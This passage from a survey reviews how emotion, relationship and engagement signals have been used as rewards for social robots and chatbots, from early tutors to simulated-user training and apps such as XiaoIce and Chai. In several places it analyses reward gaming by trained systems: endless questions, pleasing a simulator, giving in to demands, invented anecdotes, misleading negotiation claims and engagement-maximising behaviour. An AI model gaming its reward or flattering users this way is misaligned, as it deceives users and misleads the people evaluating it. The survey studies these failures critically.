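Other researchers made displayed emotion part of the goal. In 2011, Leite and colleagues rewarded their chess companion with the change in its estimate of the child's mood. The robot learned with a "multi-armed bandit" algorithm, which treats each choice as separate and is designed to maximize the reward that follows it. The changes in estimated mood therefore didn't cancel out over the game, as they would in shaping, so the robot had a direct incentive to cheer the child up.

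According to Akalin and Loutfi, the robot chose among several ways to be supportive. Including the state of the game in the mood estimate probably made it more accurate, but it could also credit the robot for the child's good luck. If a child captures a piece just after the robot offers encouragement, the estimate may rise whether or not the encouragement helped.

*Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) used children's emotions to personalize language lessons. The children played a word game on a tablet beside a robot called Tega, while commercial software estimated their engagement and valence (how positive or negative their expressions were). A weighted sum of the two was the reward for the robot's emotional responses.

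The policy came to differ from child to child, and valence rose among children with the personalized robot compared with those whose robot did not adapt. But valence was also part of the reward, so this mainly confirms that the training worked. The children also learned new words over the sessions. Word learning is an independent measure, but this alone doesn't show that they learned more than they would have with the non-adaptive robot.

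*Social Robot Helps Kids Learn Through Personalized Interactions* (Neuroscience News) reports that a yawn or a sad face from the robot Tega could lower a child's engagement or happiness. A policy rewarded for valence would learn to avoid sad faces, which may usually be right, but a child telling a sad story might want one. Park and colleagues (2019) also used Tega, as a storytelling companion, and included learning in the reward. The robot earned points for engagement and for the difficulty of its phrases relative to the child's level, on a scale from −100 to 100. This reward can favor a harder phrase even if it makes the child frown.

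Weber and colleagues' joke-telling robot adapted its mix of sounds, grimaces and three kinds of joke to each listener. It averaged the person's smiles and laughter from the punchline to the end of the joke, so reactions to the setup didn't count. Because reactions can also come late, Tseng and colleagues (2018) modeled how long people usually take to respond to a service robot, and the robot collected more reward as a result.

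Laughter is close to what users want from a robot built to entertain them. The case for rewarding a tutor for laughter is weaker, because difficult lessons can be unpleasant.

### Impatient bus callers

Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, included callers' emotion in the reward for a telephone system that gives bus times. Annotators listened to 50 recorded calls and labeled the caller's sentiment in each of 517 turns. They labeled 254 turns neutral, 253 negative and only 10 positive. Because callers so rarely sounded positive, a system can in practice use this signal to detect when it is irritating people, but almost never when it is pleasing them.

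Shi and Yu trained a detector on the sound of the caller's voice, the words, and eight features of the conversation, such as how often the caller had interrupted, pressed a button instead of speaking, or started over. The full detector had an F1 score of 0.686, compared with 0.596 for the eight features alone. The most useful of the eight was the number of interruptions so far. But Shi and Yu observed that regular callers also tend to talk over long prompts, probably because they already know what is coming.

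In the standard reward, success earned 20 points, failure cost 10 and every other turn cost 1. The new reward replaced the cost of a turn with

−5P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10P(positive)

where each P is the detector's estimated probability of that sentiment. When there was no sign of emotion, a turn still cost 1 point. In one example, a conversation that would have earned 16 points under the standard reward earned 11.49, because the system asked the same question twice and the caller snapped at it.

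To give the simulated callers used in training emotions, Shi and Yu looked for a point in a real call where the system had asked the same questions the same number of times, and copied the features of the real caller's reply. Only the eight conversation features made sense for a caller with no voice, so the reward no longer used sound or words. Only 36% of turns had a match. For the rest, one version copied a reply at random, another subtracted 2.5 points for a repeated question, and a third also subtracted a point for every interruption.

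| Reward | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Standard | 92.4% |
| Sentiment, random replies where there was no match | 93.8% |
| Sentiment, with a penalty for repetition | 94.1% |
| Sentiment, with penalties for repetition and interruptions | 94.3% |

All three sentiment rewards did significantly better than the standard one and shortened the conversations. But the version with random replies achieved most of the gain, which suggests a simpler cause than emotion. If the detector rates a caller as equally likely to be negative or neutral, the penalty for the turn is 3 points instead of 1. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the larger penalty, and the study did not test a larger per-turn penalty on its own.

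None of these rewards is potential-based, so they can change which policy is best. When Shi and Yu raised the repetition penalty from 2.5 to 10, the success rate fell sharply. A system that loses 10 points for asking again may earn more reward by giving up on something it misheard. Shi and Yu left reward shaping for future work.

A successful final turn also earns 20 points regardless of how the caller feels about the answer, even if the answer is that no bus matches the request.

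In a separate experiment, Shi and Yu gave the detected sentiment to the system as an input and trained it to imitate recorded conversations. After a negative turn, this system tended to give more help, such as an example of what to say, while a system without the sentiment input repeated a short question. The system with sentiment also chose the right action slightly more often overall.

### Sentiment and laughter in open-ended chat

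Natasha Jaques and colleagues at MIT and Google tried emotional rewards in open-ended chat, which, unlike a bus information line, has no task reward to keep the social reward in check. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), they put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 exchanges, each a user's message and a bot's reply. By *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), they had 46,061 exchanges and kept 45,179 after removing profanity and other unusable messages.

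They trained new models entirely on these records, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. This let them test a model before anyone talked to it, so it wouldn't learn abusive language from users in real time. They could also try many rewards on the same conversations.

To score sentiment, they used a program that predicts which of 64 emojis best fit a message, and gave each emoji a positive or negative weight. They measured laughter by counting strings such as "ha" and "lol". The 2019 reward combined seven measures with similar weights:

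- the user's sentiment
- whether the user's best moment came after their worst
- laughter
- the number of words the user typed
- the length of the conversation
- how close the bot's reply was in meaning to the user's message
- whether the bot asked a question

In the 2020 study, the researchers considered 30 possible measures and kept those that tended to be higher for replies that users had upvoted. Conversation length failed this test, and the number of words elicited from the user was also no longer in the reward. The user's sentiment and laughter together made up only 20% of the new reward's weight. Similarity between the user's and the bot's messages made up 30%, and the other 50% was for asking questions, sounding positive and not repeating itself, all of which the bot could do alone.

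### Why the model asked endless questions

When a chatbot learns only from old records, its estimates of how users would react to unfamiliar sentences are unreliable. There are many such sentences, because a chatbot that picks each word from a vocabulary of 20,000 can write far more than any collection contains. Some of the estimates will be much too high by chance. Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimate, so it favors these errors, and offline training can't correct them by testing the sentences on users.

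The model trained in this way learned to ask a question in every turn and to use the maximum of 30 tokens each time. When a user asked what was up, its reply began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting" and continued similarly. The reward gave half a point each for a question word and a question mark, whether or not the question made sense.

To prevent this, Jaques and colleagues added a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training maximizes

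average reward / c − KL(π ‖ p)

where π is the model being trained, p is the original language model, and c sets how strongly the penalty counts. At the level of a single word a in context s, the model earns

r(s, a) / c + log p(a | s) − log π(a | s)

The second term favors words that the original model considered likely. The third discourages the new model from putting all its probability on a few words. If the original model gives a word a probability of 10% and the new model gives it 40%, the two terms add up to log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39. Jaques and colleagues set c to 2, so using the word lowers the total by as much as losing 2.8 points of reward would.

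For a single choice with known rewards, the best compromise is to make π(a | s) proportional to

p(a | s) × exp(r(s, a) / c)

Each additional point of reward then multiplies a word's probability relative to the other words by about 1.65. A word that was already fairly likely can become one of the most likely, while a word the original model gave a very low probability stays rare unless its reward is very large. Unlike potential-based shaping, the KL penalty is meant to change which policy is best, giving up some reward to keep the text readable.

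The penalty can't tell good replies from bad ones, however. If the original model often flattered people, flattery would cost little.

### The reward and the ratings disagree

In the 2020 study, 80 crowd workers chatted with the bots for at least six turns each and gave 600 sets of ratings. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, for a total of 5 to 35. The researchers also measured users' reactions during the chats, such as positive sentiment and laughter, in standard deviations from the average.

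Two main versions used the KL penalty. One used the highest estimated value of the next word, as in ordinary Q-learning. The other used a "soft" maximum, which blends the estimates so that a single overestimate distorts the result less.

| Model | Total rating | Diversity | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before reinforcement learning | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
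| KL penalty, ordinary maximum | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, soft maximum | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

The penalty clearly helped. But people rated the soft-maximum version, which drew the most positive reactions, below the ordinary-maximum version, and they rated both well below the model trained without reinforcement learning.

The gap between the two penalized versions is small enough to be chance. In the 2019 study, in which 90 people gave 718 ratings, the soft-maximum version was rated slightly higher (14.67 against 13.98), but the ordinary version earned the most reward over the ten best conversations. The 2020 paper reprints these ratings and adds the model that both versions started from, which scored 18.59, a gap that is harder to dismiss as chance.

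Repetition explains much of it. Compared with the original model, the trained models declined most in diversity and repeated themselves more, even though the reward included two measures against repetition alongside half a dozen other qualities. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the models settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in a fairly small dataset. A cheerful reply can please someone the first time and bore them by the fourth, and a reward that scores each reply separately won't reflect most of that change. The researchers also concluded that their measures didn't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

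They then trained models on one measure at a time, with the penalty and the soft maximum.

| Only measure rewarded | Total rating | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Bot avoids repetition | 15.48 | 0.05 |
| Word overlap with the user | 14.60 | −0.18 |
| User's upvotes and downvotes | 14.53 | −0.07 |
| User's sentiment | 14.40 | 0.05 |
| User's laughter | 14.28 | 0.01 |
| Bot asks questions | 14.05 | 0.09 |
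| Similarity in meaning to the user | 12.85 | −0.11 |
| Bot sounds positive | 12.05 | 0.14 |

All of these models were rated higher than the soft-maximum model trained on the whole mixture. The margins of error are about two points either way, so the order in the middle of the table means little. Rewarding the user's sentiment gave the highest score for quality alone (2.60 out of 7) and had also given the highest total in 2019. It is therefore one of the more promising signals, although it didn't beat the original model.

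Upvotes and downvotes are closer to a judgement than sentiment is, but users seldom voted, so there was little data to learn from. Laughter was also rare. The model trained to elicit laughter became extremely supportive and cheerful. In 2019, the model trained to get people to type more became very polite but did not get the longest replies from new users.

Users reacted most positively to the model rewarded for sounding positive, but they gave it the lowest ratings. They may have matched its cheerful tone out of politeness, then given their real opinion when asked.

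## Emotion and relationship scores given by simulated users

Jaques and colleagues trained their chatbots on the recorded reactions of real people. In 2025 and 2026, several teams replaced those people with a second language model, which plays a character with a personality, a problem and often a hidden goal. After each reply from the system in training, the second model describes how the character would react and gives the character's mood a numerical score, which is used as the reward.

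Older simulators followed rules, so their programmers had to decide in advance what would please the user. A language model makes that decision itself.

### Mood as the whole reward

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this method at Tencent to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give emotional support. They wrote 500 scenarios, each with a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. For example, a character might ask for advice about a quarrel with a colleague but really want to hear that the quarrel wasn't their fault.

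The simulator opens the conversation and the system replies. The simulator then reasons about the character's reaction, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and writes the character's next message in the new mood. The conversation ends when the character has what they came for, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. The reward for the conversation is

reward = final emotion score / 100

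A conversation that ends with the simulated user's score at 80 receives a reward of 0.8, and training makes the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely. The most successful version also had to write out its thoughts before each reply, and received no reward if it left them out.

Wang and colleagues tested the model on the Sentient Benchmark, an existing benchmark for emotional support, and on everyday chat. A simulated user gave the scores in both tests.

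| Model | Emotional support | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | 83.0 |

Training raised the model's score by 65.9 points for emotional support and 24.3 for everyday chat. The trained model beat o3, a much stronger model in general, by 16.5 points in emotional support but trailed it by 20.9 in everyday chat. It seems to have learned a style that suits people in distress and is less useful elsewhere. Its scores on tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions changed by less than two points.

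During training, the model came to praise users and express empathy much more often, but it still rarely gave advice. The empathy category includes stories from the supporter's own life, so this reward may also encourage the model to invent anecdotes.

### What "verifiable" means here

In mathematics and programming, a reward is verifiable if a program can check the answer or run the code. Wang and colleagues call their emotion scores verifiable because anyone can read the written reasoning behind each change, which draws on the character's persona and goals and the conversation so far. They also wanted to avoid a separately trained reward model, whose errors a policy can exploit. They support the scores by citing a strong correlation with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established psychological questionnaire.

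Written reasoning makes a score easier to inspect, but it doesn't provide a fact to check the score against. Unlike the answer to a sum, the character's mood is whatever the simulator writes down. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the score of 79.2 mainly shows how well the system had learned to get high scores from DeepSeek-V3.

The simulator's instructions strongly affect the scores. When Wang and colleagues tested the trained model on a more reserved and demanding user, its score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. A model trained on the demanding user from the start scored lower on both tests, with 66.4 on the ordinary one and 44.7 on the harder one. They suggest that a user who reveals little gives an inexperienced model too little feedback to learn from.

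Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, rescored RLVER using three newer models and added two tests: EQBench3, which covers role-play and the analysis of conversations, and EMPA, which measures empathy suited to a particular persona. Each cell shows the original Qwen model's score, then its score after RLVER training.

| Model giving the scores | Sentient Benchmark | EQBench3 | EMPA |
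|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1, 46.5 | 42.5, 44.2 | 15.4, 26.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.6, 53.1 | 43.4, 44.0 | 16.0, 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9, 65.0 | 32.1, 32.0 | 23.0, 19.2 |

RLVER still improved the model by 33 to 46 points on the benchmark it was designed for. The original gain was 65.9 points, and some of the difference may come from how the two teams ran the test. RLVER produced almost no gain on EQBench3, and on EMPA two of the three models scored the RLVER-trained model below the untrained one.

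### Rewarding a reply against its alternatives

A good mood doesn't show that the last reply caused it. Someone who has just got the table they wanted will probably be happy however the system words the confirmation. Feng and colleagues dealt with this in LUSTER, their system for task dialogs, by having it write several replies to the same message. The simulator returns an emotion for each, which counts as 1, 0 or −1, and the reward is

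emotion advantage = (emotion after this reply − average over all the replies) / standard deviation

Suppose an annoyed user's reactions to four possible replies are scored 0, −1, −1 and −1. The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first reply gets a normalized reward of 1.73, although it only brings the user back to neutral. If the other three replies had pleased the user and scored 1 each, the same neutral reaction would get −1.73. When all the reactions have the same score, they don't affect training because they don't show which reply is better.

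The formula stops the system from getting reward for users who would have been happy anyway. It also makes errors more harmful, because a simulator that gets one reaction in four wrong can give a good reply the lowest score in the group.

The full reward adds an estimate of how much the reply helps the task in the long run. In the experiment described earlier, without this estimate, the users' mood improved while task success fell with one of the two language models. Feng and colleagues suggest that the simulated user may have reacted well to replies with invented or incomplete information.

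### Credit for each turn

The emotion advantage is computed one reply ahead, while RLVER scores the end of a conversation. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its 2,222 scenarios include comforting someone, getting to know a stranger, repairing trust after the system's own mistake, and refusing an unreasonable demand without losing the user's goodwill. The simulator tracks the user's negative emotion and the state of the relationship, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

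Every scenario has a starting point, a realistic target and a failure point. Suppose a user starts with an anger score of 80, the target is 40 and failure is 100. Ending at 60 is halfway to the target and scores 0.5, while ending at 90 is halfway to failure and scores −0.5. The final score is the average of this emotion score and a similar score for the relationship, and the published results run from −100 to 100.

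During training, each turn also receives credit for changing the user's state:

turn credit = ½ × (fall in negative emotion / 100) + ½ × (rise in relationship / 100)

If the system simply received this credit as a bonus, a conversation with many improvements would count twice, once through the final score and again through its turns. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract the conversation's average credit from each turn:

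learning signal for a turn = result of the conversation + 15 × (turn credit − average turn credit)

The "result" is how far the final score lies above or below those of other attempts at the same scenario, in standard deviations. If a conversation has a result of 0.5 and its three turns have credits of 0.04, −0.02 and 0.04, the average credit is 0.02 and the three signals are 0.8, −0.1 and 0.8. Training discourages the second reply, which upset the user, even though the conversation as a whole went well. The adjustments add up to zero, so they shift credit between replies without changing the conversation's total.

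| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average EIBench score |
|---|---|
| None | −22.4 |
| Final score only | −4.9 |
| Turn credit without subtracting the average | 10.0 |
| Full method | 22.4 |

The full method also sets a minimum for the standard deviation. Without this minimum, differences between nearly identical attempts produce large rewards, and the score drops to 14.4.

All 15 existing models that Zhu and colleagues tested scored below zero when they had to refuse a demand. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on these scenarios from −21.4 to 0.2. The score doesn't show how the model improved, because the formula includes the simulated user's anger and trust but not whether the system kept refusing. A system could therefore raise its score by giving in, if this made the simulated user less angry or more trusting.

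### Rubrics that change with the user's needs

A person in distress may first want reassurance, then someone who understands the problem, and only later a plan. Huang and colleagues argue that a fixed reward can't follow these changes, so they trained a separate model to write a new scoring rubric at every turn. Their method, CARE, scores a reply on how well it understands the user's situation, how well it acknowledges their feelings, and how far it helps them act. The rubric gives each of these a weight and lists specific criteria:

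reward = Σ weight × average score on the criteria

Suppose a warm but impractical reply scores 0.5 for understanding, 0.9 for feelings and 0.2 for action. If the user blames themselves and the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the reply's weighted total is 0.68. If the user asks what to do next and the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the total for the same reply is 0.40.

Huang and colleagues trained the rubric writer on 1,500 example rubrics and 2,800 pairs of replies. People had chosen the better reply in each pair, so human preferences affected the reward, at least indirectly. On 166 new pairs, the reply that people preferred ranked higher under the rubrics 59.4% of the time and lower 29.1% of the time, and the rest were ties. With an untrained rubric writer, the preferred reply ranked higher 49.3% of the time.

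When CARE replaced RLVER's reward, the score on the Sentient Benchmark rose from 46.5 to 91.4, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro playing the user. The score fell to 64.2 when CARE kept its criteria but fixed the weights at one-third each, and to 41.6 when it kept its weights but used the same six criteria every time. Specific criteria therefore seem to matter more than changing weights. CARE also outperformed RLVER on EQBench3 and EMPA with all three scoring models, so its gains carry over to other tests.

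The weights only partly followed the pattern that motivated the method. On average, feelings had the largest weight until about the eighth turn, when understanding's weight became larger, and action had a small weight throughout. Because training conversations lasted eight turns, the policy got little training on the later stage, when a user who feels understood might want help with what to do.

### Relationship quality as one reward among several

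The user's mood is close to the purpose of an emotional support conversation, but a good relationship is at most part of what each person wants from a negotiation. SOTOPIA is a simulated environment in which two characters with private goals talk to each other and a language model scores the result. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model there with rewards for reaching its goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge.

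GPT-4o first scored the whole conversation on each of these, then read it again and decided how much each remark had contributed, from 0 to 1. The reward for a remark on one measure is

reward = score for the conversation × contribution of the remark

Yu and colleagues put the three rewards on the same scale, averaged them, and trained a reward model to predict the average from the conversation so far. Labels based on the full conversation led to a goal score of 7.81 out of 10 in difficult scenarios, compared with 6.69 for labels that GPT-4o gave without seeing what came next.

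| Reward | Goal score (0 to 10) | Relationship score (−5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 7.21 | 2.49 |
| Relationship only | 7.24 | 3.61 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 3.41 |

Rewarding the relationship alone helped the characters reach their goals as much as rewarding the goals did. But combining the rewards raised the average score from human raters by only 0.09, from 5.80 for the goal-only model to 5.89, while it raised the score from GPT-4o by 0.60. GPT-4o had also labeled the training data, so the model may have learned some behavior that only GPT-4o scores highly.

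The method can also reward dishonesty. Yu and colleagues observe that a misleading claim can help someone win a negotiation. If GPT-4o identifies the claim's contribution, the claim gets part of the credit for the win.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, scored each turn as the conversation went along. Their reward is

reward at turn t = 0.3 × Σ wᵢrᵢ, plus the outcome score on the final turn

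The six r's measure progress toward the goal, choice of strategy, sensitivity to the other person, consistency with the character, coherence and the quality of the turn. For each, a language model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria that suit the moment, and r is the share that the reply meets. The weights w add up to 1. The model classifies the conversation as early, middle or late and sets the weights to match. Rapport, coherence and staying in character get the most weight early on, and goals and strategy get the most in the middle. In the late stage, the weights balance a clear conclusion with a good relationship.

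In one example, a character called Ethan must speed up a friend's turns in a board game without spoiling the mood. The untrained model agreed politely with everything and left the friend to suggest a one-minute limit. The trained model proposed a timer and agreed when the friend suggested ninety seconds. The relationship improved equally in both conversations. The untrained model scored zero for its goal, although the game would presumably have sped up either way.

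The formula creates an incentive to keep talking, because a turn can add reward but never subtract it. Suppose each reply meets 70% of its criteria and success is worth 1 point. With the study's discount factor of 0.95, succeeding on turn 10 earns about 2.3 points, while failing after 20 turns earns about 2.7. One criterion concerns needless stalling, which should reduce this incentive, but subtracting points for each turn would be safer.

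With GPT-5.5 as the partner, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the turn rewards reached its goal 63.3% of the time, compared with 53.2% when trained on the outcome alone and 52.5% before training. Across four benchmarks and four trained models, goal achievement rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points.

That average mixes success rates with scores out of 10, which Wang and colleagues first multiplied by 10. It also hides large differences. On the main benchmark, one weak model improved by 21.8 points and a stronger one by only 3.9. In the hardest scenarios with GPT-5.5 as the partner, two models improved and two got worse, and the average goal score barely changed (6.13 before training and 6.12 after).

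People also rated 100 of these conversations, and their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for changes in the relationship. The model therefore scores transcripts much as people do, but this doesn't show that a real person in the place of Ethan's friend would have accepted the timer.

### Pleasing the simulator

The main objection to all these methods is that a policy learns what a particular simulator scores highly, which may differ from what pleases people. Language models don't always play their characters reliably. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, gave open models from 2024 and 2025 detailed instructions for playing customers. The models failed to follow 10% to 40% of the individual instructions. Some confused parts of their goal or ended the conversation too soon. One accepted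 a refund in store credit against its instructions, and another invented credit card details that its character didn't have.

In training, such lapses produce false rewards. If a simulated customer who is supposed to insist on a cash refund gives in after a few sympathetic words, the system learns to offer sympathy instead of the refund. Mehri and colleagues reduced the problem by tracking each part of the simulated user's goal and training the simulators to follow it, which raised the simulators' average success rate by up to 14.1 percentage points. Newer models may follow instructions better, but it is harder to check whether a simulator stays true to an emotional character than whether it sticks to a refund request.

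Models also rank higher when they simulate the user themselves. In EIBench's tests of existing models, Qwen3-Max ranked third when it simulated the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself as the user and tenth with Qwen3-Max.

Researchers usually answer the objection by testing the model with a different simulator from the one used in training. Zhu and colleagues trained with Qwen3-Max and tested with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their small model scored 16.6 with the new simulator, below the 22.4 it got with the original but far above its score of −23.7 before training. Most of the drop was in comforting people and getting to know them, where success depends heavily on taste. Yu and colleagues found that their gains held with five partners and five scoring models, and concluded that the model had not learned to exploit any one of them.

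These tests make it unlikely that the systems only learned the quirks of a single model. They are weaker evidence that the systems would also do well with people, because language models are trained on similar text and may favor the same responses.

EIBench compares its simulators' rankings of models with human preferences. People talked to two unnamed models in the same scenario and chose the one that handled it better, giving more than 4,000 judgments. The human ranking correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's ranking and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. People ranked two Gemini models first and second, while Qwen3-Max ranked them fourth and eighth. Zhu and colleagues noticed that Gemini often used phrases such as "let's figure this out together", which people seemed to value more than the simulators did.

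The ranking covered only existing models, none of which Zhu and colleagues had trained on the simulator. A simulator's scores can match human judgments of ordinary replies and still be wrong for replies that a policy has learned to give because they score well.

The human test of CARE did include other trained systems. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology chose the best of three replies without knowing which system wrote each one. They chose CARE 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA, another system trained for emotional support, 23.9%. This supports CARE's lead. But they chose RLVER and MICA about equally often, although MICA had beaten RLVER by 18 to 32 points on the Sentient Benchmark, depending on the scoring model. The annotators may have missed an advantage that builds up over a conversation, because they judged single replies to someone else's problem.

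Feng and colleagues had people use the trained system itself, in nearly 100 conversations for each version. Besides the slightly higher mood ratings described earlier, users said that LUSTER had given them all the information they needed in 90.9% of conversations, against 87.8% for the version without emotion or reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't report either difference as statistically significant. The system's behavior changed more clearly. LUSTER asked for clarification in 72.7% of conversations, against 53.1% for the other version, and ended 22.2% of them warmly, against 10.2%. Users also expressed satisfaction more often (69.7% against 54.1%), but a warm goodbye can prompt a polite thank-you even when the booking is wrong.

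## Engagement and reactions in systems used by the public

In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of reward changes the way a robot learns to speak. They used more than 1,400 encounters from 12 days in a Japanese shopping mall, where a 28-centimeter robot called Sota stood beside the floor maps, giving directions and chatting with anyone who stopped. They ran the same learning rule with three rewards, one at a time. One reward counted an encounter as a success if the visitor rated it 6 or 7 out of 7, another if it ended with a farewell or thanks, and the third if it lasted at least two turns.

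The last of these measures engagement, meaning how far a user keeps taking part. Designers usually measure engagement by attention, turns, session length or return visits, which a system can log without asking the user. Engagement can be higher or lower than satisfaction. A caller may spend forty turns repeating an account number to a help line that keeps misunderstanding it, and those turns would be logged as high engagement. A visitor who asks Sota where the toilets are, gets a good answer and leaves is probably satisfied, but fails the two-turn test by speaking only once.

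Sota could talk slowly, at normal speed or fast, and give concise or detailed answers, which makes six styles. It chose among them by Thompson sampling, a bandit method that counts each style's successes and failures. If every success rate θ is equally plausible at the start, its plausibility after some encounters is proportional to

θ^(successes) × (1 − θ)^(failures)

Before each encounter, the robot draws a random success rate from each style's distribution and uses the style with the highest draw. It usually picks styles with good records, but it sometimes picks a style with few trials because that style's distribution is wide.

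Visitors entered their ratings on a tablet. For the other two rewards, three of the researchers watched live video and voted on whether the encounter had succeeded. The table shows the success rate for each style, with the number of encounters in parentheses. The last row comes from a separate run in which the robot chose its style at random.

| Style | Rating of 6 or 7 | Farewell or thanks | At least two turns |
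|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 40.9% (44) | 33.3% (96) | 59.6% (198) |
| Slow, detailed | 48.7% (39) | 0% (9) | 25.0% (8) |
| Normal, concise | 63.3% (98) | 39.2% (148) | 55.6% (99) |
| Normal, detailed | 60.8% (240) | 36.2% (105) | 50.0% (18) |
| Fast, concise | 37.5% (16) | 38.6% (114) | 44.4% (27) |
| Fast, detailed | 55.8% (43) | 0% (8) | 59.8% (117) |
| All styles | 57.3% (480) | 35.8% (480) | 57.0% (467) |
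| Random choice | 58.0% (450) | 36.9% (450) | 57.8% (450) |

When ratings were the reward, the robot spoke at normal speed in 70% of encounters. The reward for farewells slightly favored normal speed with concise answers. The reward for turns favored either slow, concise answers or fast, detailed ones. Song and colleagues suggest that slow speech gives people time to ask another question and that fast, detailed answers give them more to ask about. The slow, concise style was the robot's most frequent choice under the turns reward, but only 41% of visitors rated it highly when ratings were the reward.

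The differences between the rewards are less certain than the paper's title implies. The robot met different visitors under each reward, and several of the leading styles are nearly tied. The two scores of 0% are probably partly due to bad luck. Both styles failed in their first five trials, and the robot then tried them only three or four more times. A style that succeeds 36% of the time has about a one-in-nine chance of failing five times in a row. In the random run, 29% and 47% of encounters with these two styles ended in a farewell or thanks.

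Overall, the learned policies did no better than random choice. Song and colleagues warn against this comparison because the random run took place mainly on holidays, when the mall had different visitors. Among these holiday visitors, however, the two fast styles had the highest success rates on all three measures, so the choice of reward would have mattered much less.

### XiaoIce and the length of a session

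Microsoft launched the social chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014, and by 2018 it had 660 million users. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, give XiaoIce's main target as the average number of conversation turns per session. This rose from 5 in the first version to 23 in the fourth and then stayed there. They compare it with an average of 9 for conversations between people, although people may also be satisfied with a short conversation.

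Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot can inflate this number with replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" Such replies can keep a conversation going, but people tire of them and stop coming back. The team therefore averaged over one to six months. This only partly solves the problem, because people who leave also drop out of an average over active users, so it matters that the team also tracked the number of active users.

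Useful features can lower the average number of turns per session. Suppose someone has one 20-turn chat with XiaoIce each evening and then starts asking it for the weather each morning, which takes two turns. The average falls from 20 to 11. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that information systems treat turns per session as a sign of short-term engagement and sessions per user as a sign of long-term engagement. The weather feature is a success by the long-term measure because it doubles the person's number of sessions.

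XiaoIce learned very little of its policy directly from turns per session, though it is often described as a chatbot optimized for engagement. Zhou and colleagues model it as a Markov decision process with two levels. The upper level picks a skill, such as general chat, comforting or playing a song, and the lower level picks the reply. In practice, trained classifiers and keyword rules picked the skill, and programmers wrote the policies for most skills by hand.

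For general chat, a ranking model chose among candidate replies. Labelers had scored its training examples 0 if the reply would probably end the conversation, 1 if it would keep the conversation going and 2 if it would delight the user and drive the conversation forward, so the model learned what they thought would engage people. The part that commented on users' photos learned more directly from users, since its labels depended on how often users had followed up on a comment.

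The engineers did the rest of the optimizing by trying new features on some of the users, comparing the results and keeping what worked. A component that changed the subject when users seemed bored added half a turn per session to general chat, and photo comments doubled the length of conversations that contained images. A module for recognizing users' feelings made no significant difference to turns per session, but the number of active users on the social network Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Training a policy on turns alone would not have rewarded keeping that module. Zhou and colleagues leave joint training by reinforcement learning to future work.

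The longest recorded session lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns, about one every 15 seconds. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) presents such sessions as evidence of the chatbot's value in people's daily lives. Zhou and colleagues report the same session but warn that people could become addicted, and they set a 30-minute limit to make users take breaks. The limit cuts off the sessions that would score highest on the team's own target.

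### Continuing, retrying and coming back

Chai is an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on what Chai's users did and measured whether people returned a month later.

They tried several labels for a chatbot's reply. One was whether the user kept talking. If a conversation had N replies, the last K counted as failures and the earlier ones as successes:

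label = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages, otherwise 0

Another label was whether the user kept the reply or pressed a button to get a different one. A reward model learned to predict the label from the conversation so far. The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter language model that the team had trained further on novels. It then wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the user the one with the highest predicted reward.

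This is a mild form of optimization. The chatbot's weights did not change, so it could not learn new tactics. It could only use the best of four replies that it might have written anyway. Irvine and colleagues describe the method as a step toward full reinforcement learning.

Separate groups of new users were each given one of three reward models, or none, and followed for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the group with no reward model.

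| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

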